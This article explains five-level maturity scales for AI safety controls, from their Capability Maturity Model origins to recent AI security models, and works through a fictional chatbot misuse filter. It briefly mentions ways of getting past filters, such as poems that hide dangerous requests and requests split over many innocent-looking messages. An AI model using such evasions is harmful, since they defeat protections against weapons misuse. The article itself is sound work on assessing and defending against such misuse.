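# Maturity levels for AI safety controls: what five-level scales measure and how the weakest-link rule shapes the overall rating

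## Background: safety controls, assurance and the origin of maturity levels

A maturity level grades how firmly an organisation has established a way of working. The usual scale has five levels, from the lowest, where people each do the work in their own way, to the highest, where the organisation measures the work and keeps improving it. Software engineers devised the scale in the 1980s for the US military, and security bodies and researchers have since adapted it to organisations that build or use AI.

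An assessor who grades a dozen activities produces a dozen levels, but boards and customers tend to want one number. Some schemes follow the weakest-link rule and report the lowest level as the overall rating. Others report an average, and some of these cap it slightly above the lowest level.

### Controls and assurance

A safety control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. One example from AI is the dangerous-capability test, in which the developer's staff or outside testers give a model tasks before its release to find out whether it could help a novice do things like make a pathogen or break into a company's network. The test protects people only if a bad result leads someone to delay the release or add safeguards. A misuse filter is a program, often a second, smaller model, that screens users' requests and the model's answers and blocks the harmful ones. Developers also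 guard a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model elsewhere without the filter. If something still goes wrong, an incident procedure sets out who decides what to do, how to cut off access and whom to warn.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) distinguishes having a control from running it maturely. The alliance, an industry association, lists the controls that an AI deployment should have in a separate catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix. The maturity model describes the security programme that manages those controls, and it includes signs of partly developed practice that no catalogue would recommend. For example, an organisation that reconciles three sources of information by hand has probably reached the second level but not the third.

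Assurance is confidence, based on evidence, that a system or its controls work as claimed. Watts Humphrey introduced the five maturity levels in *Characterizing the Software Process* (1987). In the same report, he proposed that software organisations have a product assurance group to check that developers worked as they were supposed to. The group would have its own line to senior management and be 5% to 10% the size of the development staff. This kind of assurance covers how developers work. A group can confirm that engineers ran every test of a misuse filter on schedule without learning whether the filter stops a determined attacker.

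Checking can also be graded by itself. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentStripes* that the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, have seven assurance levels for the rigour of an evaluation, independent of the security functions a product claims. Their own maturity model, for AI agents that act through software tools, keeps the same separation. It rates each capability from 0 to 3 and separately records the strength of the evidence, from documentation up to independent testing.

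### The Air Force's contractor problem

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) was founded in December 1984 to improve software for the Department of Defense, whose weapons programmes suffered from late or faulty software. Watts Humphrey joined from IBM in 1986 and described what followed in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 19*. The Air Force had given the institute a list of ten demands, the first of which was help with buying software. A study of 17 major procurements had found that all were late, by about 75% on average as Humphrey remembered it, so a four-year contract took seven years. When he asked how the Air Force had picked the 17, he learned that they were all of its large systems. He replied that the Air Force did not have a selection problem, because every contractor was failing and no method of choosing could find a good one.

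Humphrey and his colleagues, including staff of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that works for the US government, set out instead to list the practices that mark competent software work, and came up with about a hundred questions. Humphrey openly acknowledged that the evidence behind them was thin and came mostly from what he had seen succeed at IBM on the OS/360 operating system.

An earlier five-stage grid, in Philip Crosby's book *Quality is Free* (1979), described how companies adopt quality practices. According to *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993), Ron Radice and others at IBM, working under Humphrey, adapted the grid to software. Humphrey then took it to the SEI and added the notion of maturity levels. By June 1987 the SEI had tried the framework on some 35 projects in ten organisations.

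In September, *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987) followed with a scoring method. A trained team would visit each bidder, normally for at least three working days, to put yes-or-no questions to the staff of several projects and ask for proof of the answers that determined the level. To reach Level 2, a bidder had to answer yes to at least 80% of all the Level 2 questions and at least 90% of the starred ones. For Level 3, the team applied the same two thresholds to the Level 2 and Level 3 questions combined, and so on for the higher levels.

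Pooling questions from different levels let a project offset weak results at a higher level with strong results at a lower one. Suppose each level had ten questions. A project with ten yes answers at Level 2 and six at Level 3 would score 16 out of 20, or 80%, and would pass for Level 3 if it also met the threshold for starred questions. Humphrey and colleagues call the percentages "arbitrarily established" in a footnote. The team then averaged the projects' levels to rate the whole organisation, so the first contractor ratings already combined ordered levels with averaging.

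The SEI expanded this into the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) and released version 1.0 in 1991. About 200 software professionals discussed it at a workshop in April 1992, and version 1.1, the classic form, followed in February 1993. Its five levels are initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimizing. Levels 2 to 5 contain 18 "key process areas", which are clusters of related work such as project planning or peer review. Six are at Level 2, seven at Level 3, two at Level 4 and three at Level 5. Paulk and colleagues write that too few organisations had reached Levels 4 and 5 to support general conclusions, so the SEI had defined those levels from the few examples it had and by analogy with other industries.

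From early on, the levels served two purposes. In a software process assessment, an organisation examined itself collaboratively to find out what to improve. In a software capability evaluation, a buyer's team audited a contractor, and its findings helped decide who won the contract or how large a fee to award. Paulk and colleagues caution that the two methods may give different results even for what looks like the same organisation, since one team may sample a whole division and another a single product line.

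Humphrey warned in 1987 that process data become less reliable once managers use them to judge individuals or teams. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 20*, he called the levels "a motivational framework" and insisted that the CMM was never for measuring an organisation. Yet the Air Force had requested the method to compare suppliers. Using a maturity level to choose an AI vendor is the same kind of comparison, which Humphrey distrusted.

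### Staged and continuous models

Version 1.1 of the CMM dropped the percentages. An organisation reaches a level only when it satisfies every key process area at that level and the levels below it, and it satisfies an area only when it achieves all of its goals. A firm that satisfies 17 of the 18 areas but fails at configuration management, the Level 2 practice of controlling versions of a product, is therefore at Level 1. A model that gives the whole organisation one level and has a full set of requirements at each step is called a staged model.

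The strict rule rested on the claim that higher-level practices depend on lower-level ones. Paulk and colleagues argue that without basic management discipline, managers sacrifice good engineering practice as soon as schedules and budgets tighten, and that measurements mean little across projects that do not share a defined process. They accept that a Level 1 firm may benefit from peer reviews, a Level 3 practice, but hold that reviews cannot be fully effective unless staff keep them up "even when fires threaten the project". If practices do depend on one another in this way, it would be misleading to credit a firm for higher-level practices when it lacks the lower-level ones, but where they do not, a strict rule needs some other justification.

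A continuous model grades each process separately and reports the results as a list, called a maturity profile. Paulk, in a later history of the CMM, recounts that work on a second version stopped in 1997 in favour of CMM Integration (CMMI), which combined software and systems engineering in a single model. The Software Engineering Institute released *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), Version 1.1* (2001) in staged and continuous editions in the same month. According to Microsoft's *Background to CMMI*, a continuous appraisal covers 22 process areas and produces a profile instead of a single number. Because most managers understand only the single number, there are also ways to convert the profile back into the five stages.

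The weakest-link rule combines features of continuous and staged models. The assessor grades every control on the same scale, as in a continuous model, but the lowest grade sets the overall rating because, as in a staged model, a strong control cannot make up for a weak one. For example, a developer with dangerous-capability tests at Level 4, a misuse filter at Level 4, weight security at Level 2 and incident response at Level 3 gets an overall rating of Level 2.

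The weakest-link rule is in one respect stricter than the staged CMM, from which these scales descend. The CMM assigned each process area to a particular level, so a firm could reach Level 2 without holding peer reviews, which belonged to a higher level. Under the weakest-link rule, a single control at Level 1 keeps the whole organisation at Level 1, even if that control is advanced and few other organisations have attempted it.

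### Levels as an ordinal scale

Paulk and colleagues describe the five levels as "an ordinal scale", meaning that the numbers give an order but not the distance between steps. Similarly, the runner in second place may finish a tenth of a second behind the winner, or ten minutes, so two runners with the same average place over several races can have very different total times. Maturity levels are unevenly spaced too. Paulk and colleagues estimate that the step from Level 1 to Level 2 can take several years and each later step about two. Steps may also differ in how much risk they remove, from a great deal to hardly any.

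Taking the lowest of several levels uses only their order, provided that a 3 for a misuse filter is equivalent to a 3 for incident response. Averaging them also requires the distances between levels. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,000 organisations using its own five-level model. For the questions on organisational processes, it assigned the levels 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points and averaged the points, which treats every step as the same size. That assumption may be serviceable for comparing regions and industries, but it does not follow from the definitions of the levels.

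### Maturity models for AI

Four models show how maturity levels came to be applied to AI. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) turns the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into a questionnaire. Its statements describe checkable actions, such as regularly evaluating and documenting bias, rather than claims like "our AI systems are fair". MITRE, which had helped the SEI in 1986, drew on CMMI's appraisal process for its model of AI adoption, which is set out in *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide* (Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues, 2023) and summarised in a later factsheet (MITRE, 2024). In May 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, released security models within days of each other. *SANS AI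 Security Maturity Model eBook* (Cochran, 2026) describes the SANS model.

| Model | Issuer | Date | Levels | Unit graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on the NIST framework | Dotan and colleagues | January 2024 | Scores for 60 statements, or for the 9 topics that group them | AI risk management, for a whole organisation or for each AI system |
| MITRE AI Maturity Model | Bloedorn and colleagues, for MITRE | November 2023; factsheet June 2024 | 5 | An organisation's adoption of AI, in 20 dimensions |
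| AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM) | Cloud Security Alliance | 19 May 2026 | 5 | An enterprise's security programme for AI, in 12 categories |
| SANS AI Security Maturity Model | Cochran, for the SANS Institute | 11 May 2026 | 5 | An organisation's AI security and governance, in 3 pillars |

The four schemes all use five levels but rate different things, as the last column shows, so a Level 4 in one is not equivalent to a Level 4 in another. MITRE's 20 dimensions include culture, partnerships and workforce development alongside testing and security, so a high level may have little to do with safety controls. One of the three SANS pillars covers using AI to strengthen a firm's own security work, not making AI safe. The Cloud Security Alliance states that its model does not determine whether a particular AI project is secure. Only the questionnaire by Dotan and colleagues explicitly lets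 an assessor score individual AI systems and then combine the scores for the organisation.

Dotan and colleagues also object to the fixed order of steps that many maturity models inherited. Some AI ethics models place written policy before practice, or the support of senior management at the last stage. That order may suit a large corporation, but in a small company the founder often starts the work, and formal policies come later, if at all. One start-up told them it feared that its real but unwritten practices would not count.

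The issuers do not think every organisation should aim for the top level. The Cloud Security Alliance advises most organisations against aiming for Level 5 in most categories and suggests Levels 3 to 4 as a reasonable target for many enterprises. The SANS Institute (2026) considers a 30-person company that has genuinely reached Stage 2, with evidence, to be more secure than an enterprise that claims Stage 3 without documents to prove it.

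There has been little time to test the newest maturity models. Mogull (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, reports more than 600 public comments on the alliance's categories and level definitions, but at launch the control objectives, which are the indicators assessors check, had not yet undergone public review. The effort needed to produce a rating also varies widely. SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026) is a 15-question online self-assessment that takes about ten minutes and returns a maturity stage, whereas under the SEI's 1987 method a trained team spent three days on site.

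## The five levels, applied to one AI safety control

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside US federal agencies, to grade how well their agencies protect information every year. They use the five-level scale in *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. It describes each level for each of 20 core questions, which inspectors answer every year, and five supplemental ones. Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026) still uses the same 25 questions.

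The questions concern cybersecurity, but the general definitions of the levels fit an AI safety control with little change.

| Level | Name | Policies and procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc | The organisation has not formalised them, and staff react to events |
| 2 | Defined | They exist in writing, but staff do not follow them consistently |
| 3 | Consistently implemented | Staff follow them consistently, but the organisation lacks measures of how well they work |
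| 4 | Managed and measurable | The organisation measures how well they work and makes changes based on the results |
| 5 | Optimized | They are part of normal operations, and the organisation regularly updates them as threats, technology and its own needs change |

The same name can refer to different levels on different scales. "Defined" is Level 2 here but Level 3 in the Capability Maturity Model and in the Cloud Security Alliance's model.

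In this example, a fictional company wants a misuse filter to stop its public chatbot from helping with tasks such as making a nerve agent or writing ransomware. The records an assessor asks for are modeled on the *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Metrics Evaluator's Guide* (2025) from CIGIE, the inspectors general's joint council, which suggests evidence for each level of each federal question.

### Level 1: ad hoc

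One engineer built the filter over a weekend, after reading that a user had got another company's chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen. She attached an open-source classifier to her own company's chatbot, and she adjusts it when someone complains. Nobody has written down what it should block. When it slowed the service one evening, a colleague switched it off until morning. The company's mobile app, built by another team, has no filter.

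CIGIE suggests no records for this level. An assessor would ask for a policy, learn that there is none, and work out what happens from interviews and the code's change history.

A Level 1 filter can still be good. The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model* (2022) acknowledges that experienced and talented people can get high-quality results from ad hoc work. But the results depend on who does the work, when, and with what tools, and the organisation typically does not record what it has learned. This engineer's filter may well be better than a rival's fully documented one. If she leaves, though, it could stop working without anyone noticing.

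### Level 2: defined

The company now writes a standard for the filter. It lists the kinds of misuse to block and the products that must have the filter, makes one manager responsible, and sets out who may switch the filter off and for how long. The chief technology officer signs it. People other than the engineer can now use the standard to check whether the filter does what the company intended. The mobile app still has no filter.

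An assessor would ask for the signed and dated standard, the procedure for changing the filter's settings, and the document that names the manager in charge. Terms of use that forbid customers to ask about weapons would not count as a standard, because they regulate customers rather than the staff who run the filter. A supplier's manual would not count either, because it explains how the classifier works but not what this company has decided to block.

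Even a proper standard does not block misuse by itself. One federal question covers how well an agency keeps an inventory of its information systems. The agency can reach Level 2 by defining how it will keep the inventory, and it needs the inventory itself only at Level 3. By the same logic, a company could reach Level 2 for a misuse filter it has not yet installed.

CIGIE advises assessors to recommend what would take the organisation to the next level, and to prefer several specific actions to one broad one. For this company, "install the filter on the mobile app" and "require a check of the filter before each release" would be better recommendations than "improve misuse prevention".

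### Level 3: consistently implemented

Over the following year, staff apply the standard everywhere. The filter runs on the website, the mobile app and the interface that business customers use to connect their own software. Nobody can release a new version of the chatbot until a colleague has confirmed that the filter is on. If staff have to switch it off during an outage, they get the manager's approval and log the times. Reviewers read flagged conversations within a day, as the standard requires, including at weekends.

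The assessor now has to find out whether staff do this for every product, all year round. The first step would be to check the company's product list against other sources. CIGIE suggests a similar check for system inventories, where a scan by an outside party may find websites the agency forgot to list. The assessor would then pick releases from different months and ask for the filter settings and approval for each.

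CIGIE encourages inspectors to consider live demonstrations, test results and monitoring data as well as documents, so the assessor could send the same forbidden request to all three products and check the responses. Some schemes rely more heavily on documents. In the SANS Institute's ten-minute questionnaire, a capability that a company cannot document can rate no higher than the second of five stages.

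A company can appear to be at Level 3 if the assessor sees only its main product, or only records from the weeks before the visit. Even a company truly at Level 3 may have a poor filter. Every product might run a filter that misses most dangerous requests in Hindi, and the staff would not know because they do not yet measure what it misses.

### Level 4: managed and measurable

Each month, testers now send the filter 1,000 dangerous requests and 10,000 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses. In the first month, 60 dangerous requests get through, a miss rate of 6%. The filter also wrongly blocks 200 harmless requests, or 2%. The company needs both figures because a filter that blocked every request would have a miss rate of 0% but be useless.

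The overall miss rate doesn't show that the filter misses more dangerous requests in other languages than in English. It let through 32 of the 800 dangerous requests in English (4%) and 28 of the 200 in other languages (14%). The company retrains the filter on more languages and checks the following month whether the gap has narrowed.

For its question about suppliers, CIGIE suggests three kinds of evidence at Level 4: the measurements, templates for collecting them consistently, and change logs showing that the agency used the data to improve. For a question about staff roles, it also suggests evidence that someone has verified the data behind the dashboards. An assessor of the filter would therefore ask for the test requests, the rule for deciding that a request "got through", the raw results, and at least one logged change that followed from a result. A company that measures but never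 acts on the results does not meet the definition of Level 4.

A dashboard of activity is the thing most likely to be mistaken for Level 4. Suppose it shows that the filter blocked 40,000 requests last month, up from 30,000. The filter may have improved, more people may have tried to misuse the chatbot, or the filter may have started blocking legitimate requests from nurses. The figure also leaves out every dangerous request that got through.

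The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' security, considers Level 4 and above effective. But a company can carefully measure a weak filter, so a high level doesn't guarantee a low miss rate.

### Level 5: optimized

Levels 4 and 5 are easy to confuse because at both levels staff fix the filter when it does badly on existing tests. At Level 5, they also routinely revise the tests, the standard and the list of forbidden uses as threats change, without anyone having to push for it.

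Suppose outside researchers publish a way to get past filters by hiding a request in a poem. Within days, the company's testers add such poems to their tests and find that 35% get through. They retrain the filter, retest it and confirm that the rate has dropped. When the company prepares a more capable model, staff also reconsider which requests to block, since the new model may give dangerous details in response to requests that the old model answered too vaguely to cause harm.

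An assessor would look for several dated trails, each leading from a researchers' report to the new test, the changed filter and the repeat test. CISA expects near-real-time monitoring at this level for several of its questions. For suppliers, CIGIE suggests an analysis showing that the agency's actions reduced threats. That is harder to show for a misuse filter because attackers improve too. A miss rate that stays at 3% while the tests get harder may be a considerable achievement.

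Automation and frequent updates are not enough for Level 5. A filter that retrains itself every night on the conversations it blocked learns nothing from the ones it missed. A company that rewrites its rules whenever it gets bad press is still reacting to events, as it did at Level 1.

### Partial achievement

Few organisations match a level exactly. The company might run its filter on every product but skip the check before two of its 40 releases, and the assessor then has to decide whether that is still Level 3.

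One approach is to set thresholds, as in ISO/IEC 33020 (ISO, 2019), an international standard for grading processes from Level 0 to Level 5. Each level above 0 has one or more "process attributes", which are properties such as whether staff plan and monitor the work. The assessor rates how far the process achieves each attribute on a four-point scale.

| Rating | Achievement of the attribute |
|---|---|
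| Not achieved | 0% to 15% |
| Partially achieved | Over 15%, up to 50% |
| Largely achieved | Over 50%, up to 85% |
| Fully achieved | Over 85%, up to 100% |

The German car industry association, VDA, has adapted this framework for software and electronics in vehicles, including machine learning. VDA's *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026) gives the rule for deriving a level from the ratings. A process reaches a level if it at least largely achieves the attributes of that level and fully achieves those of all lower levels. Applied to the company's misuse filter, with invented percentages, the rule works like this:

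| Attribute | Level it belongs to | Achievement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process achieves its purpose | 1 | 95% | Fully |
| Staff plan, monitor and adjust the work | 2 | 80% | Largely |
| Staff control the documents and other products of the work | 2 | 90% | Fully |
| The company maintains a standard process | 3 | 90% | Fully |
| Staff use the standard process | 3 | 70% | Largely |

The filter is at Level 2. Its 80% for planning and monitoring is enough for Level 2, but Level 3 requires full achievement of everything below it. If the company raised the 80% to 86%, the filter would move to Level 3 with no other change. The rule thus lets an organisation reach a level without fully achieving it, but requires full achievement before the organisation can go higher.

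Each percentage is the assessor's judgement of how completely an attribute is in place. A figure of 95% does not mean that the filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests.

Thresholds can also hide a serious gap when assessors average ratings. ISO's rules let an assessor who has looked at several instances of a process convert each instance's rating to a number from 0 to 3 and average the numbers. Suppose the filter fully achieves its purpose on the website and the mobile app but is missing from the business interface. The average of 3, 3 and 0 is 2, or "largely achieved", even though anyone can freely misuse one of the three products. ISO also lets assessors use expert judgement instead of arithmetic, or leave the ratings separate. Separate ratings are safer for a misuse filter because attackers will look for the unprotected product.

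Federal inspectors have more discretion. Under CISA's *FY 2021 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2021), an agency can reach a higher level without meeting every indicator of the lower ones, and one or a few exceptions in a sample do not automatically rule out a level. Inspectors should consider how much risk a failure creates and whether other controls compensate for it. The general instructions for 2025 no longer include this guidance, but they still encourage inspectors to focus on the practical impact of weak controls instead of on whether a control is present.

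Discretion lets an assessor distinguish between cases with the same percentage. Suppose the filter was on for 39 of 40 releases, or 97.5%. If the other release was an afternoon demonstration for staff, Level 3 is reasonable. If it was the business interface, which ran unfiltered for two weeks, Level 3 would be hard to defend. But discretion also means that two assessors may weigh the same exception differently.

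The Department of Energy requires an organisation to perform every practice at a level and at the levels below it, but counts a practice as performed if it is "largely implemented". A company therefore cannot skip a practice, though it need not do any of them perfectly. This suits safety controls fairly well, because the practice that a company would most like to skip may be the one that matters. The designer of the scale still has to define "largely" for each control, or a company may argue that a filter on two products out of three is largely implemented.

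### What to grade

A scale can grade a single control, a process, a whole organisation or a released system. Grading a single control, as in the filter example, gives the clearest instructions, because one manager can be responsible for the control and for raising it to the next level. The drawbacks are a long list of grades and uncertainty about where one control ends and another begins. The Cloud Security Alliance places guardrails, its term for filters and similar limits, under application security. It places the logging of guardrail violations under security monitoring, and plans for dealing with misuse of a model under incident response. A company with a good filter and poor logs would get a high grade under application security and a low one under security monitoring. The separate grades help the security teams but make it harder to tell how well the company handles misuse as a whole.

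One process can apply to several controls. Pre-release testing, for example, may cover the misuse filter, the model's dangerous capabilities and its reliability. Because VDA grades processes, a car maker can compare suppliers that build quite different parts. But a high grade for testing does not guarantee that anyone has tested the filter.

A single grade for a whole organisation may cover areas at very different levels. In fiscal 2025, according to the government technology news site FedScoop, an independent auditor rated the US Small Business Administration's incident response as optimized, the top level. The auditor put six other areas at Level 2, including identity and access management and contingency planning.

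A grade for a released system is closest to what users care about, because they talk to a particular version of the chatbot with a particular filter. But maturity levels suit a new release badly, because it has no track record of consistent practice or repeated revision. A maturity level also doesn't guarantee anything about the next release, since according to ISO it shows only that an organisation is capable of running a process at that level, not that it will. It therefore makes sense to test directly whether each release has the filter on and how much the filter misses, and to use maturity levels for the work behind the releases.

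### How many levels, and where to start

Published scales have between three and six levels. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, uses three for AI, according to Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment*. The Department of Energy uses four, numbered 0 to 3, and ISO uses six, numbered 0 to 5. Assessors have fewer borderline cases to settle when a scale has fewer levels, but an organisation that improves slowly can show progress sooner when it has more.

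A separate Level 0 is worth having for safety controls whose absence could lead to serious harm. The federal scale starts at Level 1, so a company with no filter gets the same level as the engineer's weekend project, which blocks some requests. The Cloud Security Alliance defines Level 1 as having no AI-specific capabilities, so it sets no objectives for that level. ISO and the Department of Energy both use Level 0 for work that nobody does, and ISO also uses it for work that fails to achieve its purpose.

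ISO's scale also orders the first steps differently from the federal one. A process has to achieve its purpose to reach ISO's Level 1, and documentation comes at Level 2. A company with an excellent written standard and no working filter would be at Level 0 on ISO's scale and Level 2 on the federal one. ISO's order also gives some credit to small firms with good but unwritten practices, like the start-up that told Dotan and colleagues it feared its work would not count. Putting performance before documentation is better for a control that has to stop something dangerous.

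### General descriptions or specific tests

The designer can describe the levels once, in general terms, or write a separate test for each control. General descriptions can cover controls that nobody had thought of when the scale was written, but specific tests leave less room for interpretation. A Level 4 test for the misuse filter might read: "Every month, staff measure the miss rate in each language the chatbot supports and record what they changed as a result." Assessors could settle most disputes about that from the records, whereas they might argue over whether a company "uses quantitative measures". But specific tests become outdated quickly, and companies may do only what they require. If the test specifies monthly testing, staff may wait three weeks to test the filter against an attack that appeared yesterday.

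Many schemes combine the two. CISA adds specific wording for each question to its general definitions. The Cloud Security Alliance sets one to three objectives per category at each level from 2 to 5, choosing ones that help tell the levels apart. It considers an organisation that meets an objective to be probably at or near that level. Organisations can substitute their own objectives if these represent the level equally well. This helps companies that want to improve, but it makes comparisons between companies less reliable.

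The Department of Energy separates how complete a practice is from how firmly it is embedded in the organisation. In its example, an inventory covers only important equipment at Level 1, includes more equipment and more detail at Level 2, and covers everything and is kept up to date at Level 3. These requirements are specific to inventories, but the requirements for embedding a practice are much the same in every area. Level 2 requires documented procedures and adequate resources, and Level 3 adds policies, assigned responsibilities, skilled staff and tracking of effectiveness.

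For a misuse filter, the completeness steps could start with English text on the main product and extend to other languages, images and every other product. The designer would write these steps specifically for the filter and reuse the general requirements for embedding. The Department of Energy merges completeness and embedding into one level, but reporting them separately would tell a reader more, because a company that runs a narrow filter with great discipline needs a different remedy from one whose broad filter depends on a single engineer.

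### Whether to aim for Level 5

The Cloud Security Alliance advises most organisations against Level 5 because it often costs much more than Level 4 and, for many uses, the small further reduction in risk does not justify the expense. MITRE bases the target on an organisation's mission, resources and business practices. The Department of Energy suggests setting a separate target for each area by weighing costs against benefits, although it designed its Level 1 to be within reach of every company in every area. Even federal inspectors may judge a security programme below Level 4 effective if that level suits the agency's risks.

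There is a good case for bringing a misuse filter on a widely used, highly capable chatbot to Level 5, because attackers keep inventing new methods and a successful one can spread online within hours. A rule that two people must approve any copying of the model's weights faces a threat that changes more slowly. Once staff always follow the rule and someone regularly checks the logs, constant revision may add little except more chances for mistakes.

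The right target level also depends on a company's size. A ten-person company that rents both its chatbot and the filter from a large provider cannot retrain the filter and may not have the staff to test it every month. A sensible target would be Level 3 for its own part of the work, which is to keep the filter switched on in every product and deal with the conversations it flags. The company should also ask the provider for recent miss rates in the languages its customers use.

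## What a level measures and what it leaves out

A maturity level measures how the provider's staff work, though customers easily mistake it for a measure of how safe the product is. It doesn't include recent miss rates, for example, so a company can't learn them from the level. Numbered security scales that look much the same can measure the maturity of a process, the effectiveness of a control, its resistance to attackers of a stated ability, or the strength of the evidence for any of these.

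### Four things a grade can report

Maturity describes how a team works, and a team that works well can still make a poor product. *From Anarchy to Optimizing*, a guide to the levels of the Capability Maturity Model, notes that a formal process does not necessarily work. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) examines maturity models for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human help. It concludes that these models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them.

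NIST defines effectiveness in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, as the extent to which controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* gives the same three-part test as the purpose of every control assessment. For a misuse filter, an assessor can check the first two parts from settings and logs. Checking the third requires real or simulated attacks, because only they show whether the filter stops anyone. NIST's shorter glossary entry for *control effectiveness* covers only whether a control contributes to reducing risk.

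NIST's longer definition measures the outcome against the requirements the organisation has set. If a company requires its filter to block dangerous requests only in English, the filter could count as effective even if it misses most dangerous requests in Hindi. A reader therefore needs to see the requirement as well as the verdict. NIST doesn't attach a five-level scale to effectiveness, and a filter's measured block rate is more useful than a level.

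Resistance is how effective a control is against a specified opponent. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for protecting a model's weights from theft. Each level is defined by the strongest attackers that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | One of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication |
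| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers, never on staff's own devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave the store of weights |
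| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

To decide which measures belong at each level, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. With the experts' help, they scored each method from 1 to 5 for how feasible it is for each class of attacker. They then placed defences against a method in the lowest level where the attackers could plausibly use it, which meant a score above 1. Eight methods scored 1 for everyone up to criminal syndicates but higher for state attackers, so a company needs defences against those eight only from SL4 upwards. The researchers then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

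A buyer can compare a security level with the attackers it fears, which is impossible with a maturity level. A system is at SL4 if it would probably defeat an intelligence agency's standard operation, but a company that has put every SL4 measure in place has only done what experts think this would take. Those experts disagreed sharply. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND offers its lists of measures as information for security teams, not as a complete standard.

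Some items on RAND's lists are themselves maturity levels. CISA has a four-stage maturity model for "zero trust", the practice of checking every request for access, even from inside the network. RAND requires the lowest stage at SL1 and one stage higher at each level up to SL4, so it treats maturity as one of many things that contribute to resistance. Australia's Essential Eight mixes maturity and resistance differently. It calls its grades maturity levels but defines them by the attacker's skill.

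A resistance grade applies only to the asset that the assessors considered. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's approach to the research ideas that improve AI systems. The five classes of attacker stay the same, but the defences differ, because an employee can give away an idea in a short conversation, whereas a thief has to copy terabytes of weights. A company at SL3 for its weights may be far below the equivalent level for its ideas. The grade can also fall while the company changes nothing, if attackers learn a method that used to be beyond them.

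Evidence strength is how thoroughly a product has been examined. The best-known scale of this kind is the seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) of the Common Criteria. Young's university lecture *Common Criteria Evaluations* lists them from EAL1, "functionally tested", to EAL7, "formally verified design and tested", which requires mathematical proof about the design. The vendor first writes a security target, a document stating what the product is supposed to do, and the evaluation then covers those claims. TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* (2014) warns that a product with a higher level is not necessarily more secure, because security targets differ. For example, a product that claims only to record who logged in could receive a higher level than one that claims to keep intruders out, if evaluators examined the first more thoroughly.

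The other three kinds of grade also need some statement of evidence. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading AI laboratories are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and adds that none of this is public. This is an informed guess, and an SL3 rating from a team that had spent months trying and failing to steal the weights would deserve much more trust.

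The table shows what a "3" would mean in each case.

| Grade | What it reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 on the five-level scale that federal inspectors use | Staff follow the procedures consistently | How much harm the control prevents |
| A 3% miss rate | In a test, 3 of every 100 dangerous requests got through | Whether real attackers would try the same things, and whether the result will last |
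| SL3 on RAND's scale | The system would probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders from stealing the weights | Intelligence agencies, and every harm other than theft |
| EAL3 in the Common Criteria | Evaluators methodically tested and checked the product | Whether the product's claims cover the buyer's needs |

A 4 would be better than a 3 in three of the rows but worse in the miss rate row, where a higher number means more misses. A grade in one row cannot be converted into a grade in another.

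### Three hard cases

Suppose a company runs its misuse filter at Level 5, but outside testers make 1,000 skilled attempts to get dangerous help from the chatbot and 300 succeed.

Both results can be right. A filter small and cheap enough to run on every message may be unable to detect a request that a user spreads over a dozen innocent-looking messages, however diligently staff retrain it. In NIST's terms, the company has implemented the control correctly and it operates as intended, but it does not produce the desired outcome. Reporting Level 5 alongside the 30% miss rate is more useful than lowering the rating to Level 3 as a warning. The lower rating would mislead the company into working on its procedures when it needs better technology, a second control or a chatbot with less knowledge of weapons.

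Suppose an engineer at another company reads the test results of every release by herself, without a checklist or records. A colleague secretly plants 50 dangerous faults to test her, and she finds 48. This makes her check 96% effective, but it is still at Level 1.

The low level still matters to a buyer because it bears on how long the performance will last. Suppose the company makes 50 releases over the next year, each with one dangerous fault, and the engineer is away for ten of them. At her usual rate, she finds about 38 of the 50 faults. A written procedure that anyone can follow would catch 40, even if it finds only 80% of faults. But replacing her with the procedure now would leave the company worse off in every week she would have been at work. It would be sensible for her to keep doing the check while a colleague learns it and writes it down.

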